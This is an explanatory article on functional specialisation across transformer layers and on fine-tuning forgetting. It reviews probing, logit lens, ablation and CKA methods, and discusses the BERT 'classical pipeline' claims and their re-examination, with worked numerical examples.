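# What different layers of a transformer language model do, and which layers matter for forgetting during fine-tuning

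## Layers, hidden states and the claims made about them

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and estimates which piece of text comes next. Most of the network consists of dozens of layers with the same internal design, arranged in sequence so that each adjusts the output of the one before. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96. Each layer has its own weights (the numbers set by training), and since at least 2019 researchers have claimed that training gives the layers different jobs, an idea called functional specialisation. The claim is usually that early layers, those near the input, deal with the surface form of words, middle layers handle abstract meaning, and late layers prepare the next word.

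Companies and researchers routinely train a finished model further on a narrower set of examples, and the model often gets worse at something it could do before. If abilities sit at particular depths, training only some layers could reduce this loss. But whether abilities sit at particular depths depends heavily on what people mean when they say that a layer "does" something.

### How a transformer computes

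The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each, called the token embedding. The network then updates the vector at each token position, layer by layer.

A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: at the word "it", an attention step might fetch something from the noun that "it" stands for. The feed-forward part, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), then works on each position separately. In a decoder, the kind of transformer behind most current chatbots, attention at a given position can draw only on that position and earlier ones. Neither part replaces the running vector. Each adds something to it. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the computation out for the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models. With h(l) for the vector that enters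 layer l, it comes to this:

a(l) = Attention(Norm(h(l)))

m(l) = MLP(Norm(h(l) + a(l)))

**h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)**

Norm rescales a vector to a standard size. After the last layer, the output step multiplies the rescaled vector by one more matrix, which gives a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities.

The running vector is called the residual stream, and its value at a given layer and position is a hidden state, or representation. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Layers "read" from it by applying a matrix to it and "write" to it by adding a vector. The final hidden state is therefore the token embedding plus everything the layers have added. What layer 5 adds stays in the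 stream unless a later layer cancels it, so layer 40 can read it directly. The paper reports hints that some components do this cancelling by writing the negative of what they read.

This arithmetic doesn't require the layers to specialise. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) raised this problem for image-recognition networks with the same additive design in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*. Deleting almost any layer from such a network does little harm. Another group had shuffled the layers of a 110-layer network, within limits, and found many orderings that raised the error only slightly. These results conflict with the traditional view that each layer computes a new level of representation from the last, such as edges, then shapes, then objects. If that were so, deleting a layer should disrupt every layer after it. This does happen in VGG, a network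 without additive connections, where deleting a layer raises the error on a ten-category image task to about 90%, the rate expected from guessing.

Greff and his co-authors proposed that an early layer produces a rough estimate and later layers refine it without changing what each number represents. They tested this on 5,000 images, using a 50-layer network divided into four stages. In the first three stages, the average difference between a layer's output and the stage's final output stayed near zero, and the spread of the differences shrank from layer to layer. The fourth stage fit the proposal less well.

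They kept the idea of levels of abstraction but placed the jumps at the borders between stages, where the width of the vector changes. A language transformer has no such borders because its residual stream keeps the same width from the first layer to the last. We therefore can't tell from the architecture where one kind of work should stop and another begin, or whether it should. A network can also mix the two behaviours. In *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017) found that residual networks tend to form new features in the first few layers and refine them in the higher ones.

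Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps from the layers of a shallower Qwen language model to those of a deeper, separately trained one. Layers matched best at the same relative depth, meaning their position as a share of all layers, from 0% at the input to 100% at the output. The researchers concluded that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers. This is evidence against the idea that extra layers add new kinds of computation. If anything, it supports specialisation, because a layer at 30% could hardly match its counterpart better than it matches a layer at 80% unless the two depths differed in some way. But gradual change from layer to layer would produce the same pattern as a division of labour, so settling the question requires other tools.

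### Probes, the logit lens, ablation and CKA

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on hidden states. For example, they might collect the hidden states of ten thousand words at layer 6, train the classifier to label each word as a noun, verb and so on, and measure its accuracy on new words. The model's own weights don't change. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, explains how a high score can mislead. A flexible enough probe can work out the answer by itself, and even a simple one may pick up something correlated with the property, such as word frequency. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang suggested also training the same probe on arbitrary labels and subtracting its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real ones.

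The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own output step to a hidden state from the middle of the network, skipping the remaining layers. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a twelve-layer model receives the sequence A B C A B. The lens might show C among the twenty most likely next tokens at layer 6, and in first place at the end. The method assumes that a hidden state halfway through already has the format that the output step expects. This assumption often fails, so nonsensical predictions from an early layer may mean only that the format is different there. On a sample passage, the lens gives no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, according to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), while a version with a small learned correction for each layer gives sensible predictions earlier.

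Ablation means removing part of a model's computation and measuring how the output changes. To ablate layer 20, researchers run the model with h(21) set equal to h(20), so that layer 20 adds nothing, and compare the predictions with those of the unmodified model. They can also remove only one component of a hidden state. Since almost any disturbance may do some harm, a careful ablation includes a control, such as removing a random component of equal size.

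CKA, or centered kernel alignment, compares two layers, or the same layer in two models. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for this purpose. Take n inputs and write one layer's hidden states for them into a matrix X, one row per input, and the other layer's into Y. Subtract the mean from each column. Then

**CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)**

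where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator measures how far two tables agree: the table of similarities between every pair of inputs at the first layer, and the same table at the second. CKA thus compares which inputs lie near which others and ignores the coordinates themselves.

Suppose each layer represents each of three sentences with a single number. Layer A has 1, 1, −2 and layer B has 10, 10, −20. Both put the first two sentences together and the third apart, and their CKA is 1. Layer C has 1, −2, 1, which groups the first sentence with the third, and its CKA with layer A is (−3)² / (6 × 6) = 0.25. The score runs from 0 to 1, and rotating a layer's space or stretching it evenly does not change it. Kornblith and colleagues argued against a measure that ignores more than these changes. They proved that if a measure ignores every invertible linear change,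 it gives all full-rank representations the same score once the vectors have at least as many entries as there are inputs. A weakness of CKA is that one can raise or lower it a lot without much change in what the network does.

### Read, used, trained

Saying that a layer "handles syntax" can mean three different things, and writers often switch between them. It can mean that syntactic information can be **read** from the layer's hidden states, that the model **uses** this information, so that its output would be different without it, or that **training** only this layer changes the model's syntactic ability. A probe supports the first claim, an ablation supports the second, and only a training experiment supports the third.

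Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, showed how far apart the first two can be. They worked with BERT, a twelve-layer Google model from 2018 that differs from a decoder in that it fills in hidden words from the context on both sides. Their method starts with a linear probe for some property, say part of speech. The probe's weights define a direction w in the space of hidden states, and one removes that direction from each hidden state h:

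h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

One then trains a new probe on what remains, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear probe does noticeably better than always predicting the most common label. With more than two labels, each round removes several directions. The cleaned hidden states then pass through the remaining layers, and one counts how often BERT still predicts the right word.

With the word visible in the input, a probe could read its part of speech at every layer with more than 80% accuracy. Removing the part-of-speech information had very different effects across layers. It lowered word-prediction accuracy most at layer 11, by about 41 percentage points, and raised it at some other layers. Being able to read a property at a layer therefore doesn't imply that the model uses it there, and the probe results alone would have given no reason to single out layer 11.

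At the final layer, the gap was even larger for information about whether a word begins a phrase. A probe identified this correctly 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer, but removing the information did not reduce BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which was 94.0% before and 94.2% after. Removing part of speech at the same layer reduced accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing an equal number of random directions left it at 89.7%, so the loss was not simply due to a smaller vector. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property reduced word-prediction accuracy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports similar results for GPT-2, which is a decoder.

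This ablation procedure removes only what a linear probe can find, and it may also remove correlated information. If the removal does no damage, the model may still have been using the information. Barez and colleagues point out that it may hold the same information in a second form or reach the answer by another route. Whether a model uses information also depends on the task. When Elazar's group hid the word from BERT, as mostly happens in BERT's training, part of speech mattered most around layer 3 and at layer 12. The group's findings also partly conflict with the best-known claim about BERT, that it works out grammar before meaning.

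We also can't safely infer how training a layer will affect an ability from how much the model uses that layer for it. Changing one layer's weights alters the input to every later layer, so training can improve or damage an ability through a layer that had little to do with it. The layers that change most during training are not necessarily the best ones to train, either. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found the largest changes in the last layers but got better results on a maths test by training the middle ones.

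### What counts as semantic

Claims about the middle layers mostly use the words "abstract" and "semantic", neither of which has an agreed meaning in this literature. Some papers call a layer semantic because a probe can predict from it a label that linguists consider part of meaning, such as who did what to whom. This result depends on the linguists' categories and has the same problems as other probe results.

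Another test is whether a sentence's hidden state stays nearly the same after paraphrase or translation. This seems closer to the ordinary sense of "meaning". But a layer that produced the same vector for every sentence would also pass, so the test is of little use without a check that sentences with different meanings have clearly different hidden states.

Other researchers test whether the hidden states are useful for further tasks, such as sorting reviews by sentiment or finding documents on the same subject. The results depend on which tasks they choose, and some tasks may need little more than information about which words occurred. Others use the logit lens, or a method derived from it, to test whether the content of a hidden state can be put into words. These methods have difficulty detecting concepts that have no single token in the vocabulary.

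A layer can pass one of these tests and fail another, so what "semantic" means in each experiment below depends on the test used. Two studies that disagree may have used different tests.

### Fine-tuning, LoRA and forgetting

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained model on a narrower set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning the examples contain the answers that the model should give. Full fine-tuning may alter every weight in the network. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W the model then computes with

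W + BA

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner width of 8, B and A together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. One can attach such additions to any layers one likes and leave out the rest, which makes LoRA a convenient instrument for testing claims of the third kind. Fixed original weights do not protect the model from forgetting, because with the addition in place it computes with the sum. They do make the damage reversible, since one can take the addition off again.

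Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. McCloskey and Cohen described it in much smaller networks in 1989 and called it catastrophic interference. Researchers usually measure it in language models by comparing average benchmark scores before and after fine-tuning. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, object that averaging lets gains cancel losses, although learning the name of one president does not make up for forgetting another. They instead define forgetting as the share of questions that the model answered correctly before and wrongly after, and backward transfer as the share that went from wrong to right. The change in the average score equals backward transfer minus forgetting.

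Imagine a test of 100 questions with four options each:

| | Right after | Wrong after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Right before** | 55 | 15 |
| **Wrong before** | 15 | 15 |

The average score is 70% both before and after fine-tuning, but the model now fails 15 of the 70 questions it used to get right.

Some of those 15 may have been lucky guesses to begin with, and Harmon and colleagues correct for that. They assume that a model which does not know the answer picks one of the k options at random. With four options, one guess in four succeeds, so 30 wrong answers imply about 10 lucky ones. To estimate how many right answers turned wrong by chance alone, they multiply the share of lucky answers before by the share of wrong answers after:

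(1 − 0.70) / (4 − 1) × (1 − 0.70) = 0.03

Subtracting 3 from 15 leaves a corrected forgetting of 12%.

The correction assumes that a lucky guess before and an error afterwards are independent. This looks doubtful, because a question that the model had to guess at the first time is surely more likely than others to need a guess the second time. Suppose the model knows the same 60 answers before and after and guesses afresh at the other 40. Luck alone will then turn 40 × ¼ × ¾ = 7.5 right answers into wrong ones. The formula subtracts only 3, so it would report 4.5% forgetting where the model has forgotten nothing. If the model instead repeats its old guesses, luck changes no answers and the formula subtracts too much. The corrected figures are better than raw counts for many purposes, but small values deserve some suspicion.

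Harmon and colleagues applied the measure to nearly 30 combinations of model and training method, on 12 public benchmarks. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, less than they had expected from earlier work on sequential training. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, caused its largest losses on questions about culture and general knowledge, but also produced substantial gains in mathematics. Some of the individual wrong answers they examined were errors of format rather than memory. Models trained heavily on code would answer with a number when the question called for a letter, or put the answer inside Python code. A scoring program may count such answers as forgetting even though the fact is still in the weights and a different prompt might bring it out.

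## BERT: does grammar come before meaning?

Before neural networks became standard, natural language processing (NLP) programs often worked as a pipeline. One component labelled each word as a noun, a verb and so on, the next worked out the phrase structure, and later ones determined who did what to whom and which expressions referred to the same thing. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) reported in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* that BERT's layers follow roughly this order. People still repeat the claim that grammar comes first and meaning later, which comes largely from this paper and from *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?* by Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019).

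### Edge probing

Tenney and colleagues used a method called edge probing, in which a small classifier predicts a label from BERT's hidden states for one or two stretches of a sentence. In "the dog chased the ball", it might receive the vectors for "chased" and "the ball" and have to label the ball as the thing acted on. It receives no vectors for the other words, so any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must have reached these vectors through BERT's attention. The researchers kept BERT's weights fixed because training them on the task could have changed what each layer encodes.

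They ran eight tasks on BERT-large, which has 24 layers. Three concern grammar: parts of speech, constituents (what kind of phrase a stretch of words forms) and dependencies (how one word relates grammatically to another). The other five mostly concern meaning: the type of a named entity, such as a person or an organisation; semantic roles (who did what to whom); coreference (whether two expressions refer to the same thing); proto-roles (finer properties, such as whether a participant acted on purpose); and the relation between two nouns, such as cause and effect.

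To say where in the network a task belongs, one needs a single number per task, and the paper defines two. For the first, one classifier sees all layers at once, blended into a weighted sum:

γ · (s(0)h(0) + s(1)h(1) + … + s(24)h(24))

Layer 0 stands for the token embeddings. The weights s(l) are positive and add up to 1, γ rescales the result, and training sets all of them together with the classifier. The centre of gravity is the average layer under these weights:

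**C = Σ l · s(l), for l from 0 to 24**

The second number comes from a series of classifiers. Classifier l may use layer l and all earlier layers, but no later ones. Its gain over the previous classifier is Δ(l) = Score(l) − Score(l−1), and the expected layer is the average layer weighted by gain:

**E = Σ l · Δ(l) / Σ Δ(l), for l from 1 to 24**

Take a network with only four layers and these scores:

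| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Score** | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| **Gain** | – | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The expected layer is (1 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.15 + 3 × 0.03 + 4 × 0.01) / 0.29 = 0.53 / 0.29, or about 1.83.

This average leaves out a good deal. It isn't affected by the 0.60 that the classifier scores from the token embeddings alone, or by the 0.11 that it never gains. Scores of 0.60, 0.81, 0.81, 0.81 and 0.89 also give 1.83, although here layer 2 adds nothing and layer 4 adds a lot. If a score falls at some layer, the formula can give an impossible result. For example, scores of 0.60, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.70 give an expected layer of −2. Tenney and colleagues saw scores fall in the last one or two layers of BERT, which they attributed to overfitting. The centre of gravity can also be the same for very different weights. For BERT-large,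 it is 12 whether all 25 levels have equal weight or layer 12 has all the weight.

### What the ordering leaves out

Part of speech came first, then constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The order was generally the same in the 12-layer version of BERT, and each task tended to appear at about the same relative depth in both models.

The two measures point to different layers, though. For many tasks, the gains were largest in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. The researchers suggest that a classifier can guess many easy cases from shallow statistics. For part of speech, it got 89% of the tags right from the token embeddings alone. It needed later layers to get the harder cases right, and the largest weights were usually on or just after the last layers that still brought a gain.

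Summaries of the paper usually omit that information for the semantic tasks was mostly spread across the layers. For proto-roles and for relations between nouns, the mixing weights were close to uniform, and the classifiers improved gradually across nearly all layers. For entity types, the classifiers got many cases right at layer 1 and the rest gradually over the remaining layers. Syntactic information was easier to locate. The paper's evidence that meaning comes late is therefore partly evidence that meaning is spread throughout the model. Tenney and colleagues left open whether BERT has trouble with these abstractions or whether semantic information is inherently harder to locate.

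Single sentences also often broke the order. One example, from the 12-layer model, begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", where "smoked" means "beat". The classifiers first label "toronto" as a place. The semantic-role classifier then settles on Toronto as what was beaten, and only after that the entity label changes from place to organisation (the team). In a strict pipeline, the entity type would come first. Another sentence begins "china today blacked out a cnn interview". Here "today" is first labelled as a date, and later "china today" is labelled as the name of a television network.

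The researchers chose these sentences as illustrations because they were ambiguous, so we don't know how common the reversals are. Each layer also has a separately trained classifier, and some of the apparent reversals may come from differences between the classifiers. Still, the examples fit a network that uses information about meaning to settle simpler questions, which a one-way pipeline could not do.

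Tenney and colleagues called their work exploratory and warned that finding a pattern in the hidden states doesn't show how the model uses it. Ablations by Elazar's group support this warning. Part of speech comes earliest in edge probing, but for visible words, removing it did the most damage near the end of the network.

### Surface, syntax, semantics

Jawahar and colleagues stated the layer story more boldly: surface information in the early layers of BERT, syntax in the middle ones and semantics in the late ones. They worked with the 12-layer model and trained a separate classifier on each layer for ten tasks about whole sentences. As input they took the hidden state of a special marker that BERT places before every sentence. These are their results, with the layer at which each task peaked:

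| Task | Category | Best layer | Accuracy there (%) | Accuracy at layer 12 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence length | Surface | 3 | 96.2 | 69.5 |
| Which word is present | Surface | 4 | 69.8 | 49.1 |
| Depth of the syntax tree | Syntactic | 6 | 41.3 | 34.7 |
| Sequence of main phrases | Syntactic | 7 | 84.1 | 76.5 |
| Two neighbouring words swapped | Syntactic | 9 | 87.0 | 86.4 |
| Tense | Semantic | 9 | 90.0 | 89.5 |
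| Subject singular or plural | Semantic | 6 | 88.1 | 84.0 |
| Object singular or plural | Semantic | 7 | 82.2 | 78.7 |
| A noun or verb replaced at random | Semantic | 12 | 65.2 | 65.2 |
| Two joined clauses swapped | Semantic | 9 | 78.7 | 74.9 |

The surface tasks do differ from the syntactic and semantic ones. Sentence length is much harder to predict from deeper layers, and at layer 12 a BERT with random weights beats the trained one by 21 points. The syntactic and semantic tasks largely overlap, with all three syntactic tasks and four of the five semantic ones peaking between layers 6 and 9. Their accuracy curves are also very flat. Accuracy on tense varies by only 0.3 points between layers 6 and 11, so it matters little which of those layers scores highest.

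Another experiment in the same paper suggests that tasks about meaning may depend on later layers of BERT at least partly because they tend to be harder. The researchers hid a verb and used a classifier to predict from its hidden state whether it was singular or plural. This is easy in "the keys are here" and harder in "the keys to the cabinet are here", where a singular noun stands between the plural subject and its verb. With no distracting noun, accuracy was 90.9% at layer 1 and peaked at 95.7% at layer 8. With four distracting nouns, it was 20% at layer 1, presumably because the classifier followed the nearer nouns, and peaked at 48.9% at layer 9. The grammatical question is the same in both cases, but the easy version needs hardly any layers.

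### The re-examination

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, first ran statistical tests on the published results of both papers. For the ten tasks in the table they used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and about 0 if they are unrelated. The τ between each task's best layer and its place in the supposed pipeline (surface, syntactic, semantic) was 0.60. Without the two surface tasks, it dropped to 0.27. When they forced each task onto a layer of its own, it dropped to 0.05.

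For the eight edge-probing tasks, the centre of gravity correlated only weakly with the pipeline order (r = 0.32, p = 0.44). The expected layer correlated very strongly (r = 0.93), but this may be weaker support for Tenney's group than it appears, because a measure of how unevenly a task's gains fall across the layers correlated almost as strongly (r = −0.87). Tasks later in the pipeline tended to have more evenly spread gains.

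A task can have a late expected layer just because its gains are spread out, even if nothing special happens late in the network. A task that gains equally at all 24 layers has an expected layer of 12.5, and the figure is much lower if most of the gains fall in the first few layers. Niu and colleagues also read the rank order of the gains off the paper's charts and found that all eight tasks made their largest gain in the first four layers, six of them at layer 1. They concluded that the data fit the pipeline no better than they fit a BERT in which surface, syntactic and semantic information run in parallel through all layers, with semantic information spread more evenly.

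They then built a new probe, GridLoc, and ran it on the ten tasks of Jawahar and colleagues with the 12-layer BERT. At each layer, a small recurrent network reads the hidden states of a sentence's tokens and gives each token a weight. The weighted hidden states form one vector per layer. GridLoc then weights the layers in the same way, and a classifier predicts the label from the result. GridLoc computes separate layer weights for every sentence, whereas edge probing learned one set for a whole task. The researchers trained the probe from 20 random starting points (seeds) for 30 rounds each, giving 600 sets of weights per task.

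τ came to 0.50 for all ten tasks and 0.13 without the surface tasks, much as before. The layer weights also turned out to be unstable:

- **Sentences.** For the task with swapped words, the first three test sentences had very different layer weights. Across tasks, the standard deviation of the most heavily weighted layer ran from 0.6 layers for tree depth to 2.4 for tense.
- **Random seed.** On the swapped-word task this standard deviation was 2.2 layers with one seed and 0.8 with another. Many sentences had their largest weight at layer 12 in one run and hardly any did in the other.
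- **Training round.** In one run on the task with replaced words, the layer weights kept shifting until about round 15 of 30.

Token position was far steadier. For nearly every sentence, the probe put its weight on the same token at every layer, and the choice made linguistic sense: the verb or its ending for tense, the subject noun for the number of the subject, and the conjunction for swapped clauses. The one exception was tree depth, where the probe favoured prepositions at layer 3 on average and nouns at layer 7, so the same kind of information, about parts of speech, appeared at different depths. Niu and colleagues concluded that BERT has linguistic structure but that depth may be the wrong way to explain it.

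I find their case against the averages hard to answer, but the GridLoc results support less than they seem to.

A tense probe looks at the verb, as grammar would lead us to expect, but this doesn't tell us how BERT arrives at the tense. Researchers also dispute whether attention weights show what a classifier relies on. A reviewer questioned the task labels too, asking why tense and the number of the subject count as semantic, and Niu and colleagues agreed that they are arguably grammatical. If we move tense and the two number tasks to the syntactic group, the two remaining semantic tasks peak at layers 9 and 12, and the syntactic tasks peak at layers 6 to 9. This order fits the pipeline, but two semantic tasks are very little evidence.

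### Has the probe just learned the task?

All these results depend on classifiers, which can score well by memorising. Most English words have one usual part of speech, so a classifier that recognises the word "ball" in a hidden state can label it a noun from memory, even if the network has computed nothing about parts of speech.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used their arbitrary-label test to measure how much a probe can memorise. This control task gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word occurred, so the probe could only memorise. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Their experiments used ELMo, an older network with two recurrent layers instead of transformer layers.

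A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on part of speech and 71.2% on the control, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The larger probe could have got most of its part-of-speech score by memorising, even though it was about as accurate as the linear one. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy.

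A comparison of ELMo's two layers shows how this objection affects claims about layer order. A linear probe for part of speech was slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that word identity is easier to read near the input, so a probe there can rely on it more. If so, part of speech may seem to come early simply because the words are still easy to recognise. For grammatical links between words, however, their simplest probe was both more accurate and more selective on the first layer.

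Several replies followed. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, start from the fact that processing can lose information but never add any:

I(T; R) ≥ I(T; c(R))

Here T is the label, R is the hidden state, c is any function of R, and I is the information that one variable carries about another. They proposed applying the control to the hidden states instead of the labels, by choosing a c that keeps only the word's identity. The difference between the two sides measures how much the context contributes. By the same principle, the hidden states of a late layer, taken together, cannot hold more information about a sentence than those of an early one. If a probe does better on a later layer, the information has become easier to extract or has moved to the token being probed.

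In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) replaced accuracy with the length of the shortest message that would convey the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. This measures how hard the labels are to extract as well as how successfully they can be extracted, and they found that it doesn't need the tuning that selectivity does.

The most direct reply is in *Probing via Prompting*. Its probe scored 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on real parts of speech, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared. Another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The control task's random labels depend on the word, and hidden states carry information about which word they represent. This contradicts the task's assumption that hidden states carry no information about the labels, so that any success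 must come from the probe itself. Low selectivity may therefore reflect the hidden states as much as the probe. Control tasks are still a useful warning against large probes, but subtracting their scores from each layer's results doesn't give a clean correction.

### Newer models

Most language models since BERT are decoders, but much of the evidence comes from BERT. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers, published up to July 2025. BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results, and BERT with its variants for 58%. 69% of the articles test only English. The 56 probing studies that report where syntax is easiest to read most often find it in the middle layers. They usually find that syntax is stronger there, but not that it is absent elsewhere.

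Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models, from BERT to an 8-billion-parameter Llama, in six languages. One probe predicted a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") and another predicted its inflection, such as past tense or plural. In English, linear probes identified the dictionary form with 80 to 100% accuracy in early layers, but accuracy fell with depth. In Turkish, it fell from 95% to 25%. Inflection, a grammatical property, remained predictable with at least 90% accuracy through nearly all layers in most of the languages.

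Selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection and close to zero for the dictionary form. The near-zero figure is less of a problem than it seems, because the control task hardly differs from the dictionary-form task. The control gives every word form a random label, and a dictionary form is also very nearly a fixed label for each word form. Li and Subramani also note that there are far more dictionary forms than inflections, which may account for part of the gap in accuracy.

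There is some evidence that models process meaning in order, and they seem to move gradually from simpler to more abstract kinds. Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, gave short texts such as "A church and organ" to two Llama models and trained classifiers on each layer. In the 28-layer model with 3 billion parameters, features of single objects (such as whether an apple is edible) were clearest at layers 2 to 7, relations between two objects at layers 8 to 12, and four-part analogies at layers 10 to 15. His few tests on grammar were inconclusive.

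The 80-layer model with 70 billion parameters did not repeat the pattern. Relations and analogies peaked at layers 12 to 16, dipped, and peaked again at layers 25 to 33. Between about layers 40 and 70, what attention added to the residual stream also zigzagged. If it carried the relation clearly at one layer, it tended to carry it weakly at the next. Random noise would also zigzag, as the small model's accuracies did. But in the large model, the highs and lows tended to fall on the same layers in different experiments (an average correlation of 0.31, against 0.06 in the small model). Noise wouldn't do that, although three of the seven experiments were adaptations of others with filler text added, so they are not fully independent. If neighbouring layers really do alternate, calling a whole block of the network "the semantic layers" hides the differences between them.

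Models of the same size can differ too. Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell idioms such as "bite the bullet" from literal sentences in two models with about a billion parameters each. In Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy peaked at 97.5% in layers 12 to 16, the last quarter of the network. In Gemma-3-1B, it was highest at the input, at 85%, and fell to about chance by the end. They had only 40 sentences, so the classifiers made one error at Llama's peak and six at Gemma's, and the difference should be tested on a larger set.

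None of this shows that the models use what the probes find. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested whether models whose syntax probes are more accurate also do better on grammar tests. For each of 32 models, they trained probes to recover a sentence's grammatical tree from the hidden states and used the layer where the probe did best, usually in the first half of the network. They measured grammar with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has one acceptable and one unacceptable sentence, and a model passes if it gives the acceptable one a higher probability.

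A score 10 points higher on the main probe went with a BLiMP score only 1.3 points higher, and the relationship was not statistically significant. Scores on a probe that predicted which word each word depends on had no relationship with BLiMP scores. Agreement between words like "themselves" and their antecedents was the only one of the benchmark's 13 grammatical phenomena to show a significant relationship. A control probe that had learned nothing about syntax also predicted scores on one kind of test, so a single significant relationship may well be a coincidence. On three of four especially hard sets of sentences, the probe's success at finding the crucial grammatical link matched the model's success on the same sentence only 40 to 60% of the time in most models.

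This study compares whole models without altering individual layers, so it can't rule out that syntax encoded in the middle layers is important to how a model works. But it does mean that a high probe score is poor evidence of that importance. Graichen and colleagues found a similar mismatch across the literature. Models handle some grammatical phenomena much better than others, but probes succeed about equally often on all of them. Only 19% of the studies they reviewed intervened in a model to see what changed. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) still describes syntax before semantics as the "emergent consensus", and partly confirms it by subtracting vectors, which requires no trained probe.

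## DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 2: meaning apart from grammar and language

Probing experiments depend on labels such as "noun" or "past tense", and a classifier can often get the label right for the wrong reason. Researchers can avoid labels by comparing sentences. If two sentences share only their grammar, whatever their hidden states have in common should come from the grammar, and the same reasoning works for sentences that share only their meaning. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni applied this idea to DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*. In an older line of research, which began with Meta's Llama 2, researchers test whether words with the same meaning in different languages, such as "flower", "fleur" and "Blume", lead to the same hidden state somewhere in the middle of the network.

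### Twins, paraphrases and translations

The DeepSeek study uses 2,098 English sentences of six to ten words, which fit 96 part-of-speech templates. "We must carefully observe the rules", for example, has the template pronoun, modal verb, adverb, verb, determiner, plural noun. Chatbots wrote the material and the researchers checked it, in part by sampling. Each sentence has three kinds of partner:

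- **Syntax twins** fit the same template but have an unrelated meaning, such as "We can barely see the stars".
- A **paraphrase** has the same meaning in a different structure, such as "The rules must be followed with care".
- **Translations** give the meaning in Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish.

The syntax centroid is the average of the twins' hidden states at a given layer. Since the twins are about unrelated things, such as stars and newcomers, their meanings should roughly cancel out and leave what the template contributes. The meaning centroid is the average of the six translations' hidden states. Neither average includes the original sentence, and the meaning centroid also leaves out the English paraphrase.

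To remove the grammar from a sentence's vector X, the researchers subtract its projection onto the syntax centroid S:

**X′ = X − (X·S / |S|²) S**

They remove meaning in the same way, using the meaning centroid instead of S. Elazar's group used the same operation on BERT, but took the direction to remove from a trained probe. Here the direction comes from an average and differs for each template or sentence.

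Suppose X is (3, 4) and the centroid points along (1, 0). The projection is (3, 0), and removing it leaves (0, 4). The squared length falls from 25 to 16, so the ablation removes 36% of it.

Subtracting the centroid itself, rather than removing the projection onto it, can create the similarity being measured. Suppose the centroid is (1, 0). The vector (0, 4) has no component along it, so removing the projection leaves the vector unchanged, while subtracting the centroid gives (−1, 4). Subtracting the centroid from both a sentence and its paraphrase therefore gives them a shared component that neither had before. Acevedo and his co-authors observed this effect in the early layers when they subtracted the vector of a Spanish translation from both members of each pair.

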